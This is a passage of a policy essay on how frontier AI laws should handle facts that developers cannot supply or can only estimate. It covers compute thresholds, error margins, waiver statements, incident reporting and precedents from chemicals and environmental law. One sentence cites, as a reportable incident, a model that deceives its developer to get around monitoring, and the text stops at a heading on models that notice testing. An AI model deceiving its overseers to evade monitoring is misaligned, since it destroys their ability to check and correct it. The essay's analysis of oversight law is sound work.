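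If the company cannot be expected to know the figure and cannot estimate it, it uses a fixed limit instead. For an upstream model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. For other general-purpose models, it is a third of 10^23 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP.

Suppose a company uses 5 × 10^24 FLOP to modify the model from the example. If it knows that training the original model took 7.2 × 10^25 FLOP, its limit is 2.4 × 10^25, so it takes on no new duties. If it does not know, its limit is 3.3 × 10^24, so it has to document the modification and meet the safety duties for a model with systemic risk.

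This default is well designed because a company almost never benefits from not knowing the real figure. A model normally has systemic risk only if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, so a third of the real figure will usually be higher than the substitute, which is a third of 10^25 FLOP. The company therefore has a good reason to ask the upstream developer for the real figure. However, the Commission can also designate a model trained with less compute as having systemic risk, and the substitute could then be too lenient.

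RAISE and the FRONTIER Act bill could use a similar default, since both count an upstream model's compute together with the compute used for later fine-tuning. For example, a regulator could presume that a modified model is above the threshold unless the company shows otherwise. That might be harsh on someone adapting a small free model, so the presumption should apply only to upstream models that the regulator lists as possibly near the threshold.

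### Estimates on both sides of a legal threshold

Suppose a developer assumes 40 percent utilization and estimates that it used 9 × 10^25 FLOP. If the estimate could be off by 30 percent, the true figure is between 6.3 × 10^25 and 1.17 × 10^26, so the model could be above or below the American threshold of 10^26. With the same margin of error, the developer can't tell from any estimate between about 7.7 × 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^26 whether the model exceeds the threshold.

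A law can settle such cases by choosing which number counts:

| Rule | Number that counts | Is the model covered? | Effect of better records |
|---|---|---|---|
| Midpoint | 9.0 × 10^25 | No | They can only bring the model under the law |
| Upper bound | 1.17 × 10^26 | Yes | The developer escapes if it cuts the error to 11 percent |
| Fixed default of 50 percent utilization | 1.1 × 10^26 | Yes | The developer escapes if its logs show 44 percent or less |

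The midpoint of an estimated range is the most accurate single number, but it gives a developer just under the threshold a reason not to look more closely. Using the upper bound gives a developer that wants to avoid the law a reason to measure better. But developers state their own margin of error, so they could understate it, for example by claiming 10 percent. A fixed default is the easiest for an official to check, but it will be wrong for developers with unusual hardware.

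The best rule for deciding whether a law applies is probably to use the upper bound of the estimate, with a standard margin of 30 percent that a developer could narrow by showing its records. Some developers would then have to write reports that they would not owe if the exact figure were known, but that is much less serious than missing a model that is practically as powerful as those the law covers. For a published figure such as energy use, readers need the central estimate and the range, because an upper bound alone would overstate the consumption of every developer with poor records.

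The European Commission has not clearly chosen among these rules for its own threshold. Its guidelines tell a developer to notify if "the estimated value" meets the threshold, which suggests using the midpoint. They also say that a developer may have to notify if it can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If an estimate is 10 percent below the threshold and every value within the 30 percent margin is equally likely, there is a 31 percent chance that the true value is above the threshold. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that counts as "reasonably likely".

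### Estimates for suppliers in sustainability reports

Companies that report on climate and other sustainability risks often lack data from their suppliers, and recent standards deal with this mainly through estimates. The International Sustainability Standards Board (ISSB) wrote one such standard, IFRS S1, for reporting these risks to investors. In January 2023, ISSB staff recommended that, for highly uncertain items, companies use "reasonable and supportable information" that is available "without undue cost or effort".

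ICAEW, an accountancy body, says that what counts as undue depends on the company's circumstances and on how much investors and lenders would benefit. The ISSB's *Basis for Conclusions on IFRS S1* explains that this relief exists partly because good outside data are scarcer in some markets, industries and parts of the supply chain, and because some companies lack specialists.

The limit applies to how much information a company must gather. The company must still prepare the disclosure from what it has, identify the amounts that are highly uncertain, and explain its assumptions and the causes of the uncertainty, according to CGMA's *What are the general requirements for disclosure of sustainability-related financial information?*. Rule 409 instead lets a company omit a fact, then requires it to disclose what it does know. The IFRS approach is better for numbers because it makes estimates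 the default, which gives companies less room to omit a figure.

The EU is moving its own sustainability standards in the same direction. The European Commission adopted a revised version on 3 July 2026, subject to scrutiny by the European Parliament and the Council, according to the law firm Beauchamps. The Commission's text requires companies to use the revised version from the 2027 financial year. According to Mondaq, the simplified standards include the "undue cost or effort" limit, let companies estimate figures for their suppliers, and drop the earlier preference for data obtained directly from suppliers.

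That last change makes sense for a carmaker with thousands of suppliers, many of which would have to guess their own emissions. A frontier AI law should still prefer cloud providers' meter readings to the developer's estimate, because a developer may rent from only two or three providers, and each probably has meters.

Under the revised European standards, a company may omit figures for the expected financial effects of its sustainability risks if it lacks the skills or resources to produce them, according to Arendt's *Revised European Sustainability Reporting Standards*. It must then describe the effects in words and identify the lines of its accounts that they would change. A frontier developer could not plausibly claim to lack the skills to estimate its compute, which it can do by multiplying chips by hours. But requiring a description in words would be useful for things that nobody can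 yet measure, including some dangers.

### False precision

The midpoint of the energy range in the example is 78,624 MWh, but the true figure could easily be 10,000 MWh higher or lower. Reporting all five digits would suggest that the developer had read the number from a meter, so rounding to 79,000 MWh is more honest.

Even two significant figures can be hard to get right. The European Commission's guidelines list one model at 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP, but their calculation for it gives 1.663 × 10^23, which rounds to 1.7 × 10^23. The difference is harmless, but it is a reason not to rely much on the second digit.

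A range can also be falsely precise. The guidelines do not specify how confident a developer must be that the true figure is within 30 percent of its estimate, so one developer might be almost certain of this while another thinks it only more likely than not. A law could require a range that the developer believes has a 90 percent chance of containing the true figure.

To calculate such a range, developers have to combine several errors. Suppose the utilization figure could be off by 12.5 percent, the length of the run by 5 percent and the number of working chips by 2 percent. If all three numbers were too low by that much, the true total would be about 20 percent higher than the estimate. But independent errors partly cancel, and the usual formula gives

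√(12.5² + 5² + 2²) ≈ 14 percent.

The formula would not be valid if one mistake caused all three errors, for example if the developer had used the records of the wrong training run.

### Estimates chosen to flatter

A developer that is free to choose its estimation method can pick the one that gives the result it prefers. Suppose a calculation from model size gives 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP and one from hardware gives 9.5 × 10^24. Only the first is over the EU threshold. The Commission accepts any method that the developer believes is accurate to within 30 percent, so the developer could use the second and argue that it had followed the guidelines.

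A developer could use the 30 percent margin to report a lower figure than the one it believes. If it thinks the figure is 1.2 × 10^25, it could report 9.3 × 10^24, because 1.2 × 10^25 is within 30 percent of that number. The Commission would probably object that the reported figure is not the developer's best judgment, but this would be hard to prove without internal emails.

Requiring both calculations whenever the developer has the data would remove most of this freedom. If the results differed, the developer would have to explain why or report a range that includes both. It should also have to use the same method for each model or explain any change.

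Officials can also check for bias over time by comparing estimates with better figures that arrive later, such as a late meter reading. Honest estimates should be too high about as often as too low. If ten independent estimates in a row are too low, chance is a poor explanation, because it would produce that result only about once in a thousand times.

Default values take the choice away from the developer, but if the regulator sets them at the average, developers with worse figures can use them to look better than they are. Suppose two developers' computers use the same amount of energy, one in a building with an overhead ratio of 1.2 and the other in a building with a ratio of 2.0. If the default is 1.6, the first developer will report its real ratio, while the second will say that it does not know its ratio and use the default. Their combined energy use will then appear an eighth lower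 than it is.

A default near the poor end of the normal range, such as 2.0, would remove this advantage and give most developers a reason to get the real number. It would also overstate the energy use of developers that cannot get it. Reports should therefore label default values so that readers don't mistake them for measurements. The regulator would also need to keep the defaults up to date, or it would repeat the mistake of using a 2009 figure for a Google search in 2023.

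### Liability for an honest error

If a developer risks a fine whenever its estimate turns out to be wrong, it will prefer to leave a blank or give a range too wide to be useful. The good-faith exceptions in SB 53 and RAISE reduce this risk. The European Commission's 30 percent margin also gives developers some reassurance, but its guidelines cover only the AI Act, not liability under other EU laws.

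Sustainability reporting distinguishes between updating an estimate and correcting an error. Arendt explains that companies using the revised European standards may update their estimates of expected financial effects in later years without this counting as a reporting error. Under IFRS S1, a company that misstated or omitted information in an earlier period must correct the amounts and disclose the nature of the error, according to CGMA.

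The same distinction would work for AI. Suppose the developer reports 79,000 MWh, and six months later the cloud provider sends a meter reading of 88,000 MWh. The developer should publish the new number and face no penalty, because it made the best estimate it could with the information it had. If it forgot to count 5,000 of its chips, it made an error and should say so, but a fine would make sense only if it was careless. If its contract gave the overhead ratio as 1.5 and it used 1.1 anyway, it made a false statement, and calling the result an estimate should not protect it.

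The law should protect honest estimates only if the developer discloses its inputs and gives a reasonably narrow range. Without the inputs, nobody can tell whether an estimate was honest. A developer that reports "between 1 and 10 million MWh" is very unlikely to be wrong, so the law should require a central figure in every case and an explanation for any range that extends more than 30 percent above or below it.

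## What the waiver statement must say and who checks it

A developer that cannot supply a fact, or can only estimate it, should have to explain why in writing, in enough detail for someone else to check. Existing rules on incomplete filings suggest that the statement should have nine parts: the item omitted, why it is missing, how the developer searched for it, whom the developer asked and what they replied, any partial information, the best estimate, what would supply the fact, the date of the next attempt to obtain it, and a signature.

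### What each part prevents

The first two parts come from sustainability reporting. GRI (2021), the foundation standard of the Global Reporting Initiative, lets a company omit most items, but only for one of four reasons: the item does not apply, the law forbids collecting or publishing the information, the information is confidential, or it is unavailable or incomplete. The company must list its omissions in the same index as the items it reports.

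A fixed list of reasons for omitting information makes it harder for a company to pass off a secret as something it does not know. An AI form should divide "unavailable" into more specific reasons: an outsider refused to provide the information, a record was lost, the cost of obtaining it would be disproportionate, or a test is unfinished. In its Phi-4 summary, Microsoft gave loss, corruption and limits on access as examples without saying which applied. Such a form would have required it to choose one.

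If only part of the information is missing, GRI requires the company to specify which part, such as the sites or subsidiaries it has no data for. Without a similar rule, a developer could describe its text data and let readers assume the description also covered its images. GRI also distinguishes between information that is unavailable and something that doesn't exist, so a company with no human rights policy reports that it has none. Similarly, a developer that never ran a biology test should say so instead of calling the result unavailable.

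US merger rules require the fullest account of a search for missing information. Before a large merger, companies must send a form to the Federal Trade Commission and the Justice Department. Under eCFR's *Transmittal Rules*, a company that cannot complete an item on the form must explain why, describe the information and documents needed for a complete answer, and state who has them. It must also describe all its efforts to get them, including who searched and where. If nobody searched, the company must explain why and describe what search would have been needed.

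These details make a vague claim of "diligent efforts" much harder to defend. An official can interview the people who searched, and she may notice that they read the contracts but never opened the engineers' chat messages. If she knows who has the missing information, she can ask for it herself. Companies also have a reason to be open about gaps, because under the merger statute an incomplete form still starts the agencies' waiting period if this statement comes with it.

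Requiring partial information and a best estimate stops a developer from using one missing number to avoid the whole question. Rule 409 already requires the partial information.

GRI also requires a company to describe the steps it is taking to obtain the information and when it expects to have it. Companies don't always do both. Vodafone Egypt marked its entry on collective bargaining agreements "Information unavailable" and explained that it was introducing a digital tool to collect the data for its new sustainability report. It gave no date for having the data, so nobody can tell whether it is late. It also did not explain why it would not already know which of its staff a union agreement covers.

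An AI developer should have to give a date for its next attempt to obtain the missing information. If the record is permanently lost, the developer should explain why another attempt would be pointless.

The signature makes one person responsible, and under the merger rules that person must be an officer or director of the corporation with actual authority to certify the form. An executive who may be held responsible for a statement will probably ask to see the letter to the data broker before signing.

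### A specimen statement

Suppose a law requires developers to list the sources of the training data they buy. The developer that bought 40 million documents from a secretive broker could file the following:

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Item omitted | Sources of 16 million of the 40 million documents in purchased dataset B-7 |
| Cause | An unaffiliated supplier has the information and refuses to share it |
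| Search | L. Ortega and two colleagues searched contracts, invoices, emails and the documents themselves, 4–22 January 2027 |
| People asked | The broker, by letter on 11 January, with an offer to tell only the regulator. It refused on 29 January, citing contracts with its own suppliers. Two former engineers, by email; one replied and did not know |
| Partial information | List of sources for the other 24 million documents (attached). The broker's sales material describes the whole dataset as "licensed web and print text" |
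| Best estimate | Of the 16 million, about 55% are forum posts, 30% news and 15% technical texts, each give or take 2 percentage points. Staff sorted a random sample of 2,000 |
| What would supply the fact | The broker's list of suppliers |
| Next attempt | 1 June 2027, before the contract comes up for renewal |
| Signed | Chief data officer |

An official can check much of this independently. The broker can confirm that it received the letter and refused, and the official can draw her own sample of documents to see whether about half are forum posts. The date of the next attempt matters because the developer will have some bargaining power when the contract is up for renewal. If the developer renews without asking for the list, it should lose the waiver.

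The statement is short, and the developer will have most of its contents on file after the search. The public version could leave out Ortega's name. For a minor item, such as the collection date of an old public dataset, the regulator could accept a statement that gives just the item, the cause and one line on where the developer looked.

### Incident reports that fall due before the facts are known

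A developer cannot postpone an incident report until it has finished a search. The SEC's rule on cyberattacks is a useful model. Item 1.05 of Form 8-K requires a public company to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material (Federal Register, 2023).

If the company does not yet know a required fact, such as the effect on its finances, it must still file on time and state that the fact is missing. It must then determine the fact without unreasonable delay and amend the report within four business days after it determines the fact or the fact becomes available.

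Some companies wanted to delay disclosing an attack until they had contained it. The SEC refused, partly because people who know about an undisclosed attack can trade on that knowledge. It also refused to allow extra time to disclose attacks on a supplier's systems, because Rule 409 and Rule 12b-21 already require a company to disclose only what it knows or can reasonably get. Companies generally do not have to question suppliers outside their regular channels of communication. That standard would be too lenient for AI. A developer whose model weights were stolen from a cloud provider's servers should phone the provider that day, whatever channel its contract specifies.

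Medical device makers have more time to send missing facts. A rule in eCFR gives them 30 calendar days after receiving a fact to submit it in a supplement. The supplement gives the original report's number and contains only new, changed or corrected information, so an official can quickly see what is different. Related device rules in eCFR require a manufacturer that files an incomplete report to explain why it is incomplete and what steps it took to get the information.

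The American AI texts have early deadlines but say little about missing information. The safety chapter of the EU's Code of Practice, which applies to developers of models with systemic risk, says more about it.

| Rule | First report | Facts missing from it | Later reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | 4 business days after the company finds the incident material | State that they are missing | Within 4 business days of getting the fact |
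| Medical devices | 30 days | Explain why, and the steps taken | Within 30 days of getting the fact |
| SB 53 | 15 days | No specific rule | Optional amendment |
| FRONTIER Act bill | 72 hours | No specific rule | Amendment "as necessary" |
| EU code | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Record the gap | At least every 4 weeks until resolved; final report within 60 days after that |

The federal bill needs a rule on gaps most, because its deadline is so short. An earlier proposal allowed 15 days, according to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*. The commentary also notes that three of the four kinds of incident that trigger a report require no harm. In those cases the developer may have little evidence at first. For example, a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring counts only if its behavior shows "materially increased catastrophic risk". The report must explain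 why the incident qualifies, and engineers could easily need weeks to determine whether it does.

Suppose a developer discovers on a Monday morning that somebody has copied its model's weights. By Thursday morning it knows which account the thief used, but its logs go back only to 3 February. Its report could give the date of the theft as between 3 and 19 February and the method of entry as unknown. It could add that a forensic firm started work on Tuesday and expects its first results on 12 March.

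Under a rule like Item 1.05, the developer would have four business days from receiving those results to amend the report. But if it never hired the firm, it would receive no results, and an official would have to prove that the developer had delayed unreasonably. The EU code avoids this problem because a developer must send an update every four weeks whether or not it has news. An AI law should require both a prompt amendment when the developer learns a new fact and regular updates until the incident is resolved.

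Companies reasonably object to early public reports. Trade associations have asked the SEC to rescind Item 1.05, and the agency published letters on the request in *Comments on Joint Petition for Rulemaking* (2025). LexBlog reports that the associations complain of premature disclosure and of class actions based on incomplete early reports.

This objection is much weaker for the proposed FRONTIER Act, because developers would report incidents confidentially to the Under Secretary, and shareholders could hardly sue over reports they had never seen. Developers might still fear the regulator, so the law should state that an early report that proves wrong is not a violation if the developer made it in good faith and corrects it promptly.

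### What officials found when they checked chemical waivers

A company can fill in every part of a statement and still give a poor reason. The best evidence on how often this happens comes from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation. Companies that make or import more than one tonne of a chemical a year must register it (Oertel, Maul and colleagues, 2017, *REACH Compliance*). They normally have to submit standard tests, for example on whether the chemical harms reproduction.

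A company may omit a test or substitute other evidence, such as results for a similar chemical, if it justifies doing so. It does not need permission first, but the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) may check the justification later.

Companies often use this option. Germany's Federal Institute for Risk Assessment (BfR) checked registrations for higher-volume chemicals in a project presented at a 2018 workshop. It found that companies deviated from the standard tests for about 70 percent of the properties it assessed, ranging from 50 to 93 percent depending on the property. The substitute data or the justifications were often inadequate. ECHA also lists waivers without correct justification among its main reasons for finding registrations non-compliant.

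The German project went through several rounds:

| Check | What the percentages count | Compliant | Non-compliant | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First screening | 1,814 registration dossiers | One dossier | 58% | 42% |
| 2018, 1,000 tonnes a year or more | Dossiers, averaged over the properties assessed | 31% | 32% | 37% |
| 2018, 100 to 1,000 tonnes a year | Same | 44% | 19% | 37% |
| Final results, 2020 | Data for each property, averaged | 45% | 24% | 31% |

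The first row combines figures from the German Environment Agency and BMUV's *REACH Compliance*. The 2018 figures are from Luch's *Concluding remarks and closing* (2018), and the last row is from the German Environment Agency's *REACH Compliance* (2020).

These figures include failures other than bad waivers. In the first screening, companies often failed because they had tested a different material from the one they registered or had not followed the test guidelines. The rows also count different things. A dossier failed the first screening if it fell short on any of seven requirements, so the drop from 58 to 24 percent exaggerates the improvement. Still, Luch reported a trend toward better justifications.

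The "undecided" column may be more worrying for an AI regulator, because it shows that specialists often could not tell whether a justification was good. *Data quality of human health data in registrations* (Brüning, 2018) describes BfR's checks, which began with yes-or-no questions. If a company relied on data on a similar chemical, the checkers asked whether it had given the required justification and whether it had identified a key study. A "no" generally made the entry non-compliant. Arguments that combined several weaker pieces of evidence needed a longer check.

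An AI waiver form should have separate fields that let an official check whether the developer wrote to the company that has the missing information, attached the reply, and gave a date for the next attempt. A page of free text would take much longer to judge.

ECHA's own checks found more failures, but ECHA did not choose the dossiers at random. According to BfR's *Mind the Gap*, 69 percent of the more than 1,000 dossiers that ECHA had checked by the end of 2013 were non-compliant. National Law Review reports that in 2024 ECHA made 313 checks, aimed at dossiers with possible gaps, and sent companies 208 decisions requesting more data.

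From 2012 to 2017, ECHA's follow-up to its compliance checks led to 692 notices that it had completed an evaluation and 114 statements that a company had still not complied. Some cases may appear in both counts, but most companies evidently supplied acceptable information once the agency insisted, so many of the original gaps were avoidable.

By the end of 2024, after 16 years, the agency had checked 15,500 registrations, or 23 percent. The law at first required it to check only 5 percent, and the German Environment Agency argued that it needed more resources. A company with a weak justification could reasonably expect to keep it for years.

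REACH waivers also differ from the ones an AI law would need. A chemical company usually argues that a test is unnecessary or that other evidence will do, whereas an AI developer would claim that it cannot get the information. The EU has a reason to welcome some REACH waivers because it wants to avoid needless animal tests. But companies in both fields save money if officials accept a poor excuse, and the German results suggest that requiring a written justification is not enough to prevent this.

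### Waivers on filing and waivers by approval

A regulator could instead require developers to get its approval before omitting anything.

| | Takes effect on filing | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Immediate | The developer waits for a decision |
| Cost to the regulator | It chooses which claims to check | It must decide every claim |
| Cost to the developer | Little, but the regulator may reject the claim later | Delay, then certainty |
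| Likely abuse | Weak claims stand until somebody checks them | Busy officials approve weak claims, and developers then rely on the approval |

Item 1.05 uses both methods. A company that does not know a fact only has to say so in its filing. But if it knows about an attack and wants to delay reporting it, the Attorney General must first notify the SEC in writing that disclosure would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety. The Attorney General can allow a delay of up to 30 days, then up to 30 more, and in extraordinary national security cases up to a final 60.

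This division makes sense because the public gets the report on time if the Attorney General refuses a delay, but a company still lacks the information if an official rejects its claim not to know something. Rejecting the claim is useful only if the company could search further, and an official can order that search just as well after the filing as before.

An AI regulator could let waivers take effect on filing and still check every one, because it will receive far fewer filings than ECHA. ECHA's 15,500 checked registrations are 23 percent of the total, so it has received about 67,000. The AI Accountability Lab had found only 80 training content summaries by December 2026. If each summary contained five waivers and an official needed a day to check each waiver, checking them all would take 400 working days, or about a year for two officials.

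Approval would be more useful when a developer claims the same waiver for its next model, because by then it has had months to change its contracts or start keeping logs. The regulator could require the developer to apply in advance and explain what it has tried since the first waiver. Developers release models often, so the regulator should have a firm deadline for its decision. The FRONTIER Act bill gives the Under Secretary 30 days to review a disputed redaction in an outside assessor's report, and the same period would be reasonable here.

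If an official rejects a waiver, the developer should normally get time to search further before it faces a fine. Otherwise every honest developer with a debatable case would want approval in advance, and the regulator would lose the benefit of the faster procedure.

### Who can check an AI waiver

The regulator needs a fuller version of the statement than the public gets, including the names of the people who searched, the letters and the relevant contract terms. The FRONTIER Act bill would require developers to send unredacted copies to the Under Secretary, and that requirement could easily cover these attachments. California would first have to choose an office to receive them.

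Auditors could check things an official cannot see from her desk, such as whether the search covered the engineers' messages. The bill would give a large developer's yearly auditor timely access to records, staff and systems. It would also bar the auditor from having a financial interest in the developer or charging a fee that depends on the result. But the audit would cover only whether the developer followed its own risk framework, so Congress would need to add the waiver statements to the audit, perhaps with a requirement to retrace a few randomly chosen searches.

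The bill has a second kind of assessor for the largest developers, those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over 36 months. These developers would have to hire a licensed organization that reports to them and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The Under Secretary could also order an extra assessment to reproduce or validate earlier findings. These assessors would be well placed to check a claim that a safety test was impossible. But they would be largely immune from lawsuits if a disaster occurred, so the threat of losing their license would have to keep them careful.

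An AI law should also expressly forbid and penalize false claims in the waiver statement, including claims about the developer's search. If a developer falsely claims that it wrote to the broker, the bans on false statements in SB 53 and the federal bill may not apply, since a letter to a broker is neither a catastrophic risk nor clearly a subject of a transparency report. The federal ban does not cover incident reports, although lying to a federal agency is generally a crime under other law.

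Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission can fine a developer up to 3 percent of turnover for intentionally or negligently giving incorrect, incomplete or misleading information in answer to a formal request. A developer with $2 billion in revenue could owe about $60 million, compared with $1 million per violation under SB 53.

The AI Office can use this power to test a doubtful claim in a public summary. It can send the developer a formal request, as it did to many companies in August 2026, and ask who searched for the missing fact and what they found. A developer that invented its excuse must then withdraw it or risk the fine. If a developer honestly lacks the fact, a careful account of its search would be good evidence that any "incomplete" answer was not negligent.

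If an executive told engineers not to look for a file, an official may never learn of it unless one of them reports it. IAPP's *A view from DC* lists whistleblower protections among the features that the state AI frameworks share, but the protection in SB 53 is for employees whose work involves managing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer who buys training data may not qualify, even if she knows that nobody wrote to the broker. A law with a waiver should protect anyone who reports a false statement about a search.

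The regulator should also publish how many developers reported each item, redacted it or claimed a waiver, and the causes they gave. ECHA publishes similar statistics for chemicals, showing how companies met each information requirement and how often they used substitutes for standard tests. With these counts, the regulator could see when so many developers claim a waiver for the same item that it should review the item.

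They would also show when one AI developer claims that it cannot get a fact that all its competitors report. Companies registering the same chemical normally submit their data together, but some opt out. ChemLinked's *ECHA Updates REACH Evaluation Statistics in 2025* (2026) reports that ECHA assessed 13 dossiers from companies that had opted out and found almost all of them non-compliant. The sample is small, and ECHA was looking for dossiers with gaps. Still, an official should probably check the lone developer's claim first.

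## Facts too important to be excused

For most gaps, a good statement and an estimate are enough. If a developer cannot trace a tenth of its training documents, readers learn less than they should, but nobody is in danger. It is more serious if a developer does not know whether its model could help someone make a biological weapon, because the answer would determine whether it should release the model and with what protections. A law that excused both gaps on the same terms would let the second developer release its model without answering that question.

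### Three items and one definition

A fact is decisive if it could change whether a developer may release a model, how it must safeguard the model, or which rules apply. An official can test for this by listing the plausible answers and checking whether any two would lead to different decisions.

The release date usually fails this test. A model's safeguards and legal duties are the same whether it came out on 3 March or 10 March. But the relief in paragraph 33 of the EU notice depends on when a model went on the market, so the date can occasionally be decisive. This causes little trouble because developers know when they released their models.

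Suppose a developer knows only that it had licenses for between 50 and 70 percent of its training data. An author considering a lawsuit would want a more precise figure. But under the current frontier AI laws, no figure in that range would stop the release or change the safeguards, so the fact is important but not decisive. It would become decisive if a legislature banned models trained mostly on unlicensed data, because 50 percent would then be at the legal limit.

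Whether the model can help make a biological weapon is decisive on any reading. If it can, the developer needs to block some requests, protect the weights from theft, and perhaps not release the model. Otherwise, the developer can let anyone use it for biology. An estimate of training compute close to a legal threshold is decisive too, though a law can settle that case by using the estimate's upper bound.

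A regulator could list the normally decisive items, but it should be able to revise the list, as the share of licensed data shows. It also shouldn't let developers judge which items are decisive, because a developer that wants to release its model will tend to think no plausible answer would have stopped the release.

### Materiality in securities law

Under securities law, a fact's importance depends on what a reasonable investor would think, rather than on the company's own view. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), a company asked its shareholders to approve the sale of its assets to its largest shareholder without fully disclosing how much control that shareholder already had. An appeals court treated a fact as material if a shareholder "might" consider it important. The Supreme Court thought this standard was too low, partly because companies afraid of lawsuits would overwhelm shareholders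 with trivial information. It held that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder "would" consider it important in deciding how to vote.

An AI law could base the same test on a reasonable official. It should set a higher bar, though, because under *TSC* a fact can be material even if it would not have changed anyone's vote. The share of licensed data is probably material to people who invest in a developer, given what Anthropic paid to settle the lawsuit over pirated books. A fact is decisive only if at least one plausible answer would lead the official to a different decision.

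*Basic v. Levinson* (1988) offers a way to judge how important a bad answer is when it is unlikely. Basic, a manufacturer, had publicly denied three times that it was in merger talks, although it was. Shareholders who had sold their shares before the merger sued. The company argued that talks are not material until the two sides have agreed on the deal's price and structure, since most talks come to nothing. The Supreme Court disagreed, holding that the materiality of an uncertain event depends on its probability balanced against its magnitude. A merger is so important to a small company that shareholders may need to know about it while it is still quite unlikely.

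The same reasoning makes an unlikely catastrophe material. Suppose releasing a model has a 1 in 200 chance of leading to an outbreak that kills 20,000 people. The average toll is 100 deaths. An official would certainly want to know about a flaw that was sure to kill two people, and this risk is 50 times worse on average.

Taken literally, though, this calculation makes almost any speculation material. A one-in-a-billion chance of killing 8 billion people has an expected toll of eight deaths, and anyone can assert such a chance without evidence. The law therefore needs a standard for the evidence behind the probability. The United States spent about a decade looking for one in its environmental law.

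### From the worst case to credible evidence

The National Environmental Policy Act, signed in 1970, requires federal agencies to write an environmental impact statement before going ahead with a major project, such as a dam, that would significantly affect the environment. Agencies often lack facts about a project's effects. In 1978 the Council on Environmental Quality (CEQ), a White House office, issued a regulation on incomplete or unavailable information.

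Under the 1978 text, which the Federal Register (1986) reprints, an agency always had to disclose a gap in relevant information. It had to get the missing fact if the fact was "essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives" and the cost of getting it was not exorbitant. If the cost was exorbitant, or if nobody knew how to get an important fact, the agency had to weigh the need for the project against the possible harm. If it then went ahead, it had to include a "worst case analysis" and say how probable the worst case was.

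Agencies and companies complained that one can always imagine something worse than any given worst case. In 1983 CEQ proposed guidance that would let agencies ignore harms below some initial threshold of probability. Critics replied that this would weaken the analysis of unlikely disasters, and CEQ withdrew the proposal. In 1986 it dropped the worst-case requirement, which it said could "breed endless hypothesis and speculation". Some commenters suspected that agencies disliked the requirement because they did not want to admit what their projects might do. CEQ answered that the new rule would not let such agencies avoid doing so.

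The 1986 rule kept the duty to obtain an essential fact unless the cost was exorbitant. For facts that remained out of reach, the Code of Federal Regulations (2012) lists four things that the impact statement had to contain:

1. A statement that the information is incomplete or unavailable.
2. An explanation of why it matters for judging the harm.
3. A summary of the credible scientific evidence that does exist.
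4. The agency's own evaluation of the harm, using methods that scientists generally accept.

The evaluation had to cover even unlikely catastrophes, as long as the analysis had credible scientific support, did not rest on "pure conjecture", and stayed within reason. This is a good answer to the one-in-a-billion problem because requiring evidence filters out invented dangers, whereas a minimum probability would also filter out real but unlikely ones.

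Three choices that CEQ explained in the Federal Register are useful for an AI law. It kept the word "exorbitant", which one commenter had defended as a deliberately high standard for agencies reluctant to look for information. It required agencies to include "responsible opposing views", so an agency could not summarize only the scientists who agreed with it. It also refused to replace "significant" harm with "material" harm. Whether a harm is significant depends partly on how uncertain it is and whether it involves unknown risks, so an agency could not use its own ignorance as a reason to dismiss a harm as unimportant.

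### What became of the rule

The Supreme Court approved the change in *Robertson v. Methow Valley Citizens Council* (1989). The Forest Service had decided to permit a ski resort in Washington State without knowing how development around it would affect a herd of mule deer. An appeals court held that the Service had to analyze the worst case. The Supreme Court reversed, because the Act had never required such an analysis and CEQ had good reasons for dropping its own requirement. It also held that the Act forbids uninformed decisions but not unwise ones, so the Service could still approve the resort if it had honestly described the danger to the deer.

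CEQ lowered the cost standard in 2020 from "exorbitant" to "unreasonable". In 2023 Congress put a similar standard into the Act. When an agency decides what level of review a project needs, it need not do new research unless the research is essential to a reasoned choice among alternatives and its cost and duration are not unreasonable. Congress did not add the four statements or the clause on catastrophes to the Act.

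That clause was still in CEQ's regulations in January 2025, according to FindLaw's *Incomplete or unavailable information*. President Trump then revoked the 1977 executive order under which CEQ had issued binding regulations, and CEQ rescinded those regulations, effective April 2025. Federal agencies now follow their own procedures. The rescission covered all of CEQ's regulations, so it is not evidence that the rule on missing information had failed.

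### A dangerous capability that testing cannot settle

Suppose a developer has trained a model, K, for $150 million and does not know whether it would enable someone with a biology degree to produce a known virus. Under the 1986 rule, the first question would be whether the developer could find out without exorbitant cost. CEQ counted delay and staff time as costs, and told agencies to judge costs in light of the needs of the whole program, without weighing them against the severity of the harm. Hong and colleagues ran a laboratory trial with novices for $1.9 million. A trial at that price would cost about 1.3 percent of what the developer spent on training. That amount is clearly not exorbitant, although a year's delay might be.

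For safety facts, one advantage of leaving the severity of the harm out of the comparison is that a developer cannot avoid a trial by arguing that the danger is probably small, when the trial is meant to determine whether it is.

If the developer cannot wait for a trial, or if the trial leaves the question open, it would write the four statements. They might look like this:

| Statement | Possible entry for K |
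|---|---|
| The gap | The developer does not know whether K would enable a biology graduate to produce a known virus |
| Why it matters | If it would, the developer must block most virology requests and keep the weights private |
| Existing evidence | K answers laboratory questions better than most virologists. Nobody has tried it in a laboratory. Of five outside biologists, two expect it to help a great deal and three expect it to help a little |
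| Evaluation | A 10 to 30 percent chance that K provides this help, with the forecasters' reasoning, and an account of how an outbreak could start from one user |

The two dissenting biologists are included because of the rule on opposing views. The 1986 rule would not strictly require the range of probabilities, but CEQ encouraged agencies to include one when it was fairly reliable and would put the analysis in perspective.

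Some of this information could help an attacker by revealing which model the experts worry about and why. Charnock and colleagues suggest giving the public a summary and sending sensitive details to regulators or trusted third parties through secure channels. That would suit the third and fourth statements. The first two should be public, because people should know that a developer is releasing a model without having settled the question.

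An AI law would have to require more than the four statements. In environmental law, a public official weighed the evidence afterward and signed a decision, though *Robertson* allowed that decision to be unwise. A company that wrote the same statements about K would also decide what to do about them, and it earns money only if it releases the model.

### Models that notice they are being tested

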